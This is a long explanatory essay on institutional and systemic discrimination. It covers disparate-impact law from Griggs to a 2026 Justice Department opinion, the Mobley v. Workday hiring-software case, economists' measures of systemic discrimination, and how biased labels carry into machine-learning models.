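Some critics think such definitions make every difference between groups count as discrimination. The economist Thomas Sowell argues in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018) that groups differ in age, location, schooling and much else, so we should not expect equal outcomes even without discrimination.

The philosopher Jorge Garcia argues in "The Heart of Racism" (1996) that racism consists of ill will towards people, or a lack of proper concern for them, because of their race. He thinks an institution can be racist, but only if such attitudes have affected how it works. In his view, people who call a rule racist because of its effects alone overlook what makes racism a vice. The word can also be an obstacle in practice. When Louise Casey found in 2023 that the Metropolitan Police was still institutionally racist, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, accepted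 her findings but refused to use the term, which he considered ambiguous and politicised.

Sowell is right that a raw disparity does not prove discrimination, but a careful definition of institutional discrimination requires a rule that causes the disparity. Most people who use the idea also ask whether the organisation needs that rule. For example, a basketball team, unlike an accountancy firm, has a good reason to prefer tall people.

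Another philosopher, Tommie Shelby, replied to Garcia in 2002 that someone can wish a group well and still act on racist beliefs about it, and that such beliefs matter because they help to maintain an unjust social order. A simpler reply is that Garcia's argument is about racism, and one can accept all of it without changing one's mind about discrimination. The clerk who applies the minimum loan size is not a racist, and the bank may not be either, but people in the neighbourhoods where it writes no mortgages may still have a legitimate complaint. Whether to call this "discrimination" is partly a choice about language, but it matters much more in court, because a rejected applicant can sue only over what the law covers.

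### Griggs v. Duke Power

The US Supreme Court considered this question in 1971. For years, Duke Power had confined black workers at a plant in North Carolina to the labouring department, where the best job paid less than the worst job anywhere else. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, made this illegal in 1965. The company then let black workers apply for the better jobs if they had a high school diploma or passed a standardised test. In that state, 34% of white men but only 12% of black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas, hired before the requirement, were doing the same jobs well.

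The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job and both disproportionately kept out black workers. The Court said that good intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for a group. This kind of discrimination is called disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, where the employer treats people differently because of their group.

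*Griggs* is an imperfect example of discrimination without prejudice. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the finding of innocent intent was controversial, since the plant had been segregated and the company introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court decided the case as if the finding were correct, so its rule does not depend on what the managers thought.

The rule comes from Title VII, not the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. Someone who challenges a government policy under that guarantee therefore has to prove a discriminatory purpose, while a job applicant suing under Title VII does not.

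### How a disparate-impact case works

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A hypothetical warehouse company that gives applicants an online test can illustrate the order of proof. Of 200 white applicants, 100 pass, and of 100 black applicants, 30 pass.

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Here the pass rates are 50% and 30%, so the black rate is 0.6 of the white one. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of an adverse impact.
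2. The company must then show that the test is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". It might do this with data showing that people with higher scores make fewer mistakes in the warehouse.
3. If the company succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact, such as a short trial shift.

The words "particular practice" exclude many cases. In *Wards Cove* (1989), cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company were held mostly by non-white workers and its other jobs mostly by white workers, but the Supreme Court ruled that these figures alone did not make a case. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of a Chicago lamp manufacturer that had filled its entry-level jobs largely by word of mouth, because passively waiting for employees' friends to apply was not a practice for which the company was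 liable. Word-of-mouth hiring, one of the clearest examples of institutional discrimination in sociology, can therefore fall outside the law on disparate impact.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Britain borrowed the idea from *Griggs* in its Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, and EU law has a close equivalent. Both now call it indirect discrimination and apply it regardless of motive. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a defence if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, the rule must be a "proportionate means" of achieving such an aim, so a tribunal can weigh the harm to the group against the benefit to the employer.

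The UK Supreme Court applied this principle broadly in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants who wanted promotion had to pass a general skills test, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, though nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the candidates had to explain the gap before they could complain about it. The court disagreed. It required them to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but not to explain the reason for it. The Home Office could still defend the test as justified.

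*Essop* matters for computer models because people who can count the rejections often cannot explain them.

### The Justice Department's opinion of 2026

The United States government has been moving in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases. Its chair then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's long-standing interpretation of Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the government, answered that it was not.

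In the Office's view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way of detecting hidden intent, so an employer should be liable only if a practice reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The Office would keep all the steps of proof but make them much harder for applicants. It presumes that tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related. If challenged, the warehouse company would only have to show that its test was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The applicants would have to prove that the test itself caused the gap, and that their alternative would work as well and cost no more.

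The best argument for the opinion is about incentives. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did best, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. This denied promotion to people who had earned it, and they sued and won in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the pressure on the city came from disparate-impact law itself. Almost any hiring method affects some group more than another. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever the numbers are uneven, the easiest precaution is to hire by race until they are even, which is plainly disparate treatment. The Office adds that the 1978 guidelines ask an employer to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items to validate one test, which is a lot for an ordinary business.

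A group of former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July, summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that this wording does not mention motive. They also object that the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and offers no evidence that the usual interpretation pushes employers into hiring by race. They are especially worried about software, and call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

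The former officials have the better argument about the statute. Congress required employers to demonstrate "business necessity", which is hard to read as "convenient". Title VII already bans intentional discrimination in a separate provision, so the disparate-impact provision would add little if it too depended on likely intent. The Justice Department's concern about quotas is reasonable, but *Ricci* suggests that courts can already punish an employer who overreacts.

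The Supreme Court may disagree. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although Congress had written that part to cover discriminatory results. The Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII read the same way. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), legal scholars and attorneys expect the office's opinion to support a future challenge to *Griggs*.

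### What the opinion binds

The opinion does not change Title VII. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in federal court. Many states also have their own laws. New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025, and Illinois and Maryland have passed bills to codify it. The opinion does not extend to age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. The Office of Legal Counsel saw no similar problem there because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect category, as it does race.

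Federal agencies have acted on it quickly. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations in July but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records under Title VII.

The EEOC had not issued a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines themselves by early December 2026. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the agency put such a rule on its regulatory agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by 20 October it had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. If the agency issues a final rule, the four-fifths rule will lose its official standing there, but an applicant will still be able to use the same pass rates as evidence in court.

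The EEOC may do more damage to future claims by collecting less data. According to the employment law firm Ogletree, the same agenda includes a plan to end the annual report in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Without these counts, disparities are harder to notice, even for an employer who wants to fix them.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US test of how these rules apply to hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They claim the tools use biased training data or reproduce employers' past discrimination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

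Workday denies this. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that customers control their own hiring. But Duke Power could also have said that its diploma requirement looked only at qualifications. If the case is about disparate impact, the software can be unlawful even if it never receives an applicant's race.

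In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued in July, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged enough to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage anyone. She let the disparate-impact claims continue, and they became the main part of the case. She also had to decide whether Workday could be liable, since it was a software company and not the employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but that it could count as its customers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

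In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age claim. Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 she let disparate-impact claims proceed again (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). In June she kept the claims under California law because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, case summary).

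The next decision is whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse those classes and break up the existing age group. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the 15,000. It says three features are at issue, two companies built them using different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

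These arguments come from one side, but they show how hard it may be to apply the *Griggs* rule to software. Duke Power's workers knew which requirement had kept them out, but an online applicant may not know whether a program ranked them low or a recruiter never opened the file. Without that information, it is difficult to identify a particular practice. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it.

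If courts adopted the Justice Department's opinion, the race claims would be even harder to win. One of the disputed features compares an applicant's résumé with the job advertisement, and Workday's lawyers could easily argue that this is rational or helpful. The opinion does not cover the federal age claims.

Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. Workday has data from testing its tools for bias, but the applicants may never see it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

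## How past discrimination turns into neutral-looking qualifications

Workday's spokesperson says its hiring software looks only at job qualifications. But people's qualifications depend partly on how others have treated them. If an employer turns a woman away because of her race, she has less experience to offer the next employer, who may then prefer a more experienced applicant without considering race. In *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) developed a way to define and measure how much of a gap between groups arises this way.

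### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Suppose that all the applicants to an invented company were equally able when they left school. Other employers have since discriminated, so 60% of the white applicants have work experience but only 40% of the black applicants do. The company hires them at these rates:

| | With experience | Without experience | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30% | 20% | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26% |
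| Black applicants | 26% | 16% | 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20% |

Total discrimination is the whole gap between equally qualified people, here 6 percentage points. Direct discrimination, which is treating people differently when their applications are otherwise the same, accounts for 4 of the 6 points, because the company favours white applicants by that much whether or not they have experience.

To find the rest, suppose the company started treating black applicants as it treats white ones. It would hire 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24% of them, still 2 points below the white rate. Those 2 points are systemic discrimination, caused by what other employers did earlier. An audit study of this company would miss them because researchers give both groups the same experience.

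In symbols, the decision rule *A*(*g*, *s*) is the chance that the company hires someone from group *g* whose application shows the signal *s*. The signal here is just whether the person has experience. Let *p*(*g*, *s*) be the share of equally qualified people in group *g* who have that signal. Direct discrimination occurs wherever *A*(*w*, *s*) and *A*(*b*, *s*) differ. Total discrimination, summed over all the possible signals, is

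T = Σ *p*(*w*, *s*) *A*(*w*, *s*) − Σ *p*(*b*, *s*) *A*(*b*, *s*)

which one can rewrite as

T = Σ *p*(*w*, *s*) [*A*(*w*, *s*) − *A*(*b*, *s*)] + Σ [*p*(*w*, *s*) − *p*(*b*, *s*)] *A*(*b*, *s*)

The part with a difference in *A* is average direct discrimination, and the part with a difference in *p* is systemic discrimination. With the company's numbers, the direct part is 4 and the systemic part is 2. The systemic part would be zero if experience did not affect anyone's chances, however unequally the two groups had acquired it.

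This formula values the missing experience by how much it would raise the hiring rate of black applicants. It could instead use the increase for white applicants, and in the example the answer is the same because experience adds 10 points for everybody. But suppose the company hired only 12% of inexperienced black applicants, so that experience added 14 points for them. The total gap would be 8.4 points, and the systemic part would be 2.8 points using the increase for black applicants or 2.0 using the increase for white applicants. Bohren and colleagues accept both versions and also suggest averaging them.

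### Three economists and a cancer test

All of this depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues use an invented clinic to illustrate the problem. A nurse practitioner takes and records each patient's medical history. A physician then reads the file, talks to the patient, and decides whether to recommend a test for bowel cancer. In the example, three economists study whether race affects the recommendation, and each holds a different factor equal when comparing black and white patients.

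| | What is equal | Who gets more recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | The nurse's file, and what the patient tells the physician | Black patients, by a little |
| Economist 2 | What the patient tells the nurse and the physician | White patients, by a little |
| Economist 3 | Whether the patient really has cancer | White patients, by a lot |

Economist 1 runs a normal audit and concludes that the physician discriminates against white patients. Economist 2 lets the nurses write their own files and finds that they use more serious language for white patients than for black patients with the same history. The physician seems to know this and partly corrects for it, which explains the first result, but the correction is too small. Economist 3 tests a representative group of patients for cancer and finds that black patients are also less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents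 had the disease, because their families saw doctors less often.

All three economists are correct, since each answers a different question. Economist 1 starts with the finished file and measures only what the physician does with it. Economist 2 starts before the nurse's interview, so the nurse's bias counts too. Economist 3 starts with the disease, so everything that makes a black patient's cancer harder to see in the file counts.

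### The iterated audit

Running an ordinary audit at each stage and adding up the results isn't enough. If employers discriminate only slightly when they choose interns, but nobody gets a permanent job without an internship, a small gap at the first stage will cause a large one later. But recruiters who know that internships are unfairly distributed might give them less weight, and then even severe discrimination in choosing interns would do little further damage.

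Bohren and colleagues therefore propose an iterated audit, which also measures how one decision affects the next. Researchers can first measure how much experience people lose to early discrimination, then how much employers care about experience. If the signal is too complicated for that, as with a letter or an essay, they can include material produced by discrimination in some applications and see how employers respond.

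They tried the step-by-step version on five car-parts and car-dealership companies, in an industry where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. Each job received applications from four fictitious high school graduates, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively black names. In each pair, one applicant had previously worked at a similar business. They sent about 1,000 applications in all.

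| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% called back | 13.2% called back | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% called back | 27% called back | 4 points |

After adjustment for differences between cities, the gap among inexperienced applicants was 13 points. A single previous job roughly doubled a black applicant's chance of a callback but raised a white applicant's by only about a fifth. So employers discriminated most against the people who most needed the job. (The narrowing of the gap with experience is less certain than the gap itself, as it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.)

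To work out how many people would get that first job, Bohren and colleagues asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers' answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. The researchers also counted local vacancies and found a median of eight. They concluded that in a town with that many openings, about half of the discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic.

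A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs in each round, and each application succeeds or fails independently. About 70% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants get a job in the first round. In the second round, 82% of white applicants and 62% of black applicants get one, a gap of 20 points. If black applicants had as much experience as white applicants, but employers treated them as they do now, 71% would get a job in the second round, so about 9 of the 20 points are systemic.

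But valuing the missing experience at white applicants' rates cuts the systemic part to about 4 points, or a fifth of the total, because experience helps white applicants much less. The estimate of "about half" is therefore less solid than it appears. It also relies on what managers said about their own hiring, and the Milwaukee study of employers' answers about Chad gives some reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

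The finding about the number of jobs is easier to trust because it follows from simple arithmetic. Hardly anybody of either race gets experience if a town has one vacancy, while nearly everybody does if it has 50, on the same assumptions. The racial gap in experience is largest in towns between these extremes, and Bohren and colleagues suggest that governments should focus on entry-level discrimination there.

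### Letters of recommendation

Earlier studies had found that referees describe similarly qualified men and women differently. It is hard to tell from real letters how much this matters, because the candidates also have different records. For their other experiment, Bohren and colleagues had a language model, ChatGPT, write the letters. They gave it résumés for candidates in mechanical engineering and computer science, changing only the names. One letter called Jacob "a self-driven, highly capable professional", while another called Mary "a diligent professional with strong communication skills".

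The researchers recruited 296 managers who were hiring for technical jobs. Each manager rated four candidates on how likely they were to recommend them for the next stage, and estimated an hourly wage. The managers knew that the researchers would use their ratings to match them with similar real applicants, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The applications came in three sets:

| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
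|---|---|---|
| A | A man's | Written for a man |
| B | A woman's | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | A woman's | Written for a woman |

Sets A and B differ only in the candidate's gender, so a gap between them is direct discrimination. Sets B and C both have women's names, so a gap between them must come from how ChatGPT wrote about women. The managers estimated wages 21% higher for set A than for set C and were more likely to recommend the candidates in set A. The differences between A and B were small and not statistically significant, and the wage estimates were slightly higher for the women, so the wording of the letters accounted for essentially all of the gap between A and C.

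Bohren and colleagues began with one example letter for each of four candidates and checked that these showed the gender differences reported in earlier research. They then asked ChatGPT for more letters with a similar tone and vocabulary. The experiment shows that such wording can do a lot of harm, but not how common it is, so the 21% figure should not be read as the harm that real referees' letters do to women.

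It is also unclear which words did the harm. The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding, but these scores explained almost none of the gap. Someone who measured the letters only this way might have concluded that they were harmless.

In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 9,000 real reference letters for 2,900 economists seeking their first academic jobs. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter emphasising ability, and between two and three points more likely to get one emphasising hard work. In experiments with academics and other graduates, recruiters favoured women over men with the same letter, but women tended to get worse letters, which cancelled much of that advantage. Where referees held stereotyped or uninformed views about gender,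 women ended up about 5% behind men.

Most referees in these experiments chose the letter they thought would help the candidate most, but they underestimated the value of praising women's ability.

### Distorted signals and lost skills

When a biased referee calls a woman engineer diligent, the letter distorts the evidence about her ability but doesn't make her a worse engineer. Employers who discriminate by keeping someone out of an apprenticeship, however, may change the ability itself, leaving that person worse at welding than people who completed one. Bohren and colleagues call the first effect informational and the second technological.

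The diploma rule in *Griggs* was mainly an informational problem, since workers without diplomas were doing the same jobs well. Work experience is harder to classify, because a year in a car-parts shop may teach someone the trade or only show that another manager once trusted them. The callback experiment does not show which.

A later decision-maker can sometimes correct for distorted evidence. For example, a black defendant is less likely to have a clean criminal record than a white defendant who is equally likely to behave while on bail, partly because police officers stop and charge black people more often. A judge who knows this can give a black defendant's record less weight. But the judge would then treat two people with the same record differently because of race, which is direct discrimination by the economists' definition.

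If the problem is lost skill, interpreting the file differently won't help. The employer can offer training or accept lower productivity for a while, or someone can stop discrimination at the earlier stage. Changing the incentives may also help. Bohren and colleagues cite research which found that female chess players in France improved after a French rule required teams to include a minimum number of women, while female players elsewhere did not.

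Sometimes the evidence is missing rather than distorted. In one online experiment, recruiters chose between male and female workers who did equally well on a task, and picked the men 28 percentage points more often. Hiring managers then saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had picked that worker. This hurt the best women, who had no chance to show their scores, and if anything slightly helped the weakest. A noisy test has much the same effect in Phelps's model of statistical discrimination. An employer cannot make up for the missing scores by adding a few points to every woman's application, because those scores would have helped some women and hurt others.

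People seem reluctant to make a correction even where one is possible. In an earlier version of their paper, revised in 2023, Bohren and colleagues describe an experiment in which hiring managers rated applicants whose work histories reflected the racial gap that Pager had measured in Milwaukee. The researchers told the managers about Pager's study and explained how the gap in experience had arisen. The managers still rated the applicants with black names and shorter histories about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, almost entirely because of the histories.

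In another experiment, the researchers assigned workers to groups at random and told everyone that one group's scores were too high and the other's too low. The first judges saw the scores and corrected for only some of the bias. The next judges saw only the first judges' assessments and made no significant correction, even though they earned more for being accurate. The warning could hardly have been clearer, so just telling recruiters about past discrimination probably won't do much.

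People can also change their behaviour because they expect discrimination. The same paper reports an experiment in which two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of effort, and one paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those who expected this worked less hard. They therefore earned less from the other company too, although it treated both groups alike.

### Child protection in Michigan

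Experiments with invented applicants cannot show how much such effects matter in real institutions. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200,000 reports of child abuse or neglect in Michigan. A screener on the state's hotline decides whether a report deserves an investigation. If it does, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to put the child in foster care.

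The researchers wanted to compare black and white children who were equally likely to suffer maltreatment if they stayed at home. They measured maltreatment by whether the authorities investigated the family again within six months. But nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed.

Baron and colleagues avoided this problem by using Michigan's system for assigning cases. Calls go to whichever screener has waited longest, and most investigations go to the next investigator in a rotation, so each one's mix of cases is close to random. Some screeners and investigators are involved in almost no removals. Nearly all the children in their cases stay at home, so the researchers could estimate the average risk for each race from what happened to those children later. For all reports, the estimated risk was 12.9% for black children and 14.1% for white children.

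Black children were therefore at slightly lower risk on average, but the authorities removed them more often. At equal risk, reports about black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care, a gap equal to 55% of the overall removal rate of 2%. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found that black children were also more likely to be removed across the country as a whole.

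Screeners accounted for between 13% and 19% of the Michigan gap. They sent black children's cases to investigation 5 percentage points more often than white children's when the risk was equal, but investigators removed 3% of the white children and about 4% of the black children they investigated. Five extra investigations per hundred reports therefore led to only about 0.15 to 0.2 extra removals. Investigators caused the rest of the gap, so a reform that changed only hotline screening would leave most of it in place.

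It is less clear which children this harms. Among children whose families came to the authorities' attention again, or would have, investigators and screeners together removed 8.5% of the black children but only 4.5% of the white children. That is a gap of 4 points, compared with about half a point among other children. Other research in Michigan found that foster care improved school results and reduced later crime for children whose cases could have gone either way. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the authorities may be failing white children in dangerous homes by giving their parents the benefit of the doubt. White and black investigators were each more lenient with families of their own race, and the large majority of investigators are white.

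Baron and colleagues acknowledge that a new investigation is not the same as new abuse. If teachers and doctors are quicker to report black families, black children will appear to be at higher risk than they are, and the true disparity is larger than 55%. The researchers chose this measure to separate what the child protection agency does from what other people do before they call it.

### When controls hide discrimination

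Lending studies that compare only applicants with the same finances can miss earlier discrimination that affected those finances. Similarly, controlling for experience at the invented company (comparing only applicants with the same experience) would give a gap of 4 points instead of 6. Economists would call experience a bad control here because discrimination has affected it.

Leaving out all the controls is not a safe alternative. The raw gap may include differences that have nothing to do with discrimination, or conceal some of it. The Michigan data contain an example of each problem:

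| Gap between black and white children, in percentage points | Raw | With controls | At equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener orders an investigation | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Investigator removes the child | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Controlling for factors such as the child's age and sex and the type of allegation made the gap look too small at both stages. The raw figures were slightly too high for screeners and much too low for investigators.

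Mortgages are the best-known example of this dispute. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analyses applications in New York State in 2022, where lenders refused black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often than white applicants. Of that gap, 6.1 points came through differences in the applicants' finances, such as income and debt, and 1.9 points were a direct effect of race (the 0.1-point discrepancy is due to rounding). One could use these numbers to claim that lenders discriminate fairly little or that the racial gap is large.

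Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the journalist Michael Hobbes mocked earlier mortgage studies for removing "the influence of all of the other racist systems" and then finding no racism. That is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from such a study that race doesn't matter, but it is less fair to the method, which is a sensible way to find out how a lender treats an application. It would also be wrong to attribute all 6.1 points of the gap to discrimination, because a decomposition shows that income and debt account for the gap but not why they differ between groups.

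Comparing only the people who register with those who are hired can also be misleading. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those whom employers hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the agency shortlisted women at 76% of the rate for men for full-time jobs and 79% for jobs with mid-range salaries, so women were less likely to be considered for some of the better jobs.

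Even the column for race can be unreliable. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues) found that Michigan investigators recorded a different race from the one the family reported for 8% to 9% of black and white children, and that this hid about 24% of the disparity in foster care. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2023) makes the more general point that people discriminate according to the race they perceive, which may differ from the race recorded in the data.

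### Who chooses the starting point

Bohren and colleagues let the researcher choose the starting point, and critics could reasonably object that this also lets the researcher choose how much discrimination to find. Systemic discrimination is zero by definition if the starting point is the finished application. If the starting point is birth, and the researcher assumes that everyone is equal then, the entire raw gap counts as discrimination, which is the inference Sowell warns against.

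People's own choices are especially hard to classify. Women may take jobs with flexible hours, or avoid asking for a raise, partly because of how they were raised. Bohren and colleagues say that a researcher can count the results as systemic discrimination or leave them out, and that which to do is still an open question.

In an invented case in *Privilege Scores* (2025), a bank's model gives Amina a 0.3 probability of repaying a mortgage, and the bank turns her down. She argues that the figure would be 0.97 in a world without gender discrimination. The bank could answer that the difference comes from her career path, which it regards as a legitimate reason to consider her a higher risk. They could agree on every number and still disagree about whether she had suffered discrimination.

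The choice of starting point is therefore partly a value judgement. This is also true of the conventional approach, because an economist who compares only identical applications has chosen the latest possible starting point, often without mentioning it. Bohren and colleagues at least require researchers to state their choice, and they cite Rose for the view that nobody can measure discrimination without deciding which factors are relevant to a decision.

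The objection also overstates how much the choice of starting point decides. Once a researcher has picked one, it is still a factual question whether earlier employers discriminated, how much experience people lost as a result, and how much the next employer values that experience. The purpose of a study often narrows the choice too. Someone investigating disparate impact in hiring will usually want to compare people who can do the job equally well. A state that runs both the hotline and the investigations can reasonably start with the phone call, since the state controls what happens after the call.

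A starting point does not determine who is to blame. If the invented company treated black and white applicants identically, the remaining 2-point gap would be the fault of the employers who had denied black applicants their first jobs. Someone could accept that the gap was systemic discrimination and still think those employers, or the government, should pay to correct it.

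## What a learning algorithm takes from discriminatory records

A hospital that wants to predict who has a disease usually has to train its model on its doctors' diagnoses. If the doctors overlooked more cases in one group than in another, the model will underestimate that group's risk by more, even if the programmers made no mistakes. This pattern, often called "bias in, bias out", holds for many records, but in some circumstances a decision-maker who discriminates produces data that favour the people they discriminated against.

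### How a model copies the recording rule

Imagine a town with two groups of 1,000 people, A and B. In each group, 200 people (20%) have kidney disease. Doctors have diagnosed half of the cases in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they take group B's complaints less seriously. The hospital's files therefore contain 100 cases from group A and 50 from group B, which makes the disease look twice as common in A (10% against 5%).

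As with the bank's borrowers, a patient's best possible score is the recorded share among people with the same entries. If the file contains only each person's group and diagnosis, the model will score everyone in A at 10% and everyone in B at 5%. With more features, the score for someone in group *g* with features *x* is

P(diagnosed | *x*, *g*) = P(ill | *x*, *g*) × P(diagnosed | ill, *x*, *g*)

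as long as doctors never diagnose a healthy person. P(ill | *x*, *g*) describes the patients, while P(diagnosed | ill, *x*, *g*) describes the doctors. The file gives only the product of the two, so the algorithm cannot tell a rare disease from a common one that doctors often miss.

Adding symptoms to the file makes the model more useful but doesn't fix this. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with severe symptoms and 40% of people with moderate symptoms are ill, and that doctors miss cases at the same rates as before. The model will score a patient with moderate symptoms in group A at 20% and a patient with severe symptoms in group B at 15%. If the hospital is short of specialists, it will refer the patient from A first, although the patient from B is more likely to be ill.

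If the doctors had diagnosed a quarter of the cases in both groups, every score would still be too low, but the scores would rank the patients in the right order. A hospital that only needs to know whom to see first can use records that miss the same share of cases in each group.

### Testing the model on the same records

Developers usually train the model on part of the file and check how well it predicts the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot catch the doctors' error, because the same doctors made the diagnoses in both parts. The table uses the average squared gap between score and outcome to compare the trained model with one that gives each person the correct risk.

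| | Error against recorded diagnoses | Error against who is really ill |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model (10% for A, 5% for B) | 0.069 | 0.176 |
| Correct model (20% for everybody) | 0.085 | 0.160 |

A developer who had only the hospital's files would reject the correct model.

A program that searches for suspicious labels can fail for the same reason. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for biased labels by checking where they differ from a model's predictions. When the bias was most severe, this method underestimated it because the model had learned the wrong labels, so its predictions matched them.

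To measure the effect of biased labels, researchers need test labels without that bias. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added the bias themselves. In seven datasets popular in fairness research, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. Before they changed any labels in a US income dataset, the model's rate of correctly identifying high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap grew to 21 points when they mislabelled a fifth of the high-earning women, and to 55 when they mislabelled all of them.

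They also tried removing women from the training data. With 80% of the women gone the gap was 9 points, and with all of them gone it was 21. So mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did about as much harm as leaving out every woman. (The test labels were clean only in the sense that nobody had tampered with them. Any bias in the original files is still there.)

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that, when the labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether. Their evidence is thin, because in six of their eight comparisons the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation.

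### Deleting the protected attribute

Suppose the hospital deletes the column that records each person's group but keeps addresses, and that 90% of group A live in the north of the town and 90% of group B in the south. The north then has 900 people from A, with 90 recorded cases, and 100 from B, with 5, so its recorded rate is 9.5%. The same calculation gives 5.5% for the south. A model that has only the address will give group A an average score of 9.1% and group B 5.9%, so nearly two-thirds of the original five-point gap remains.

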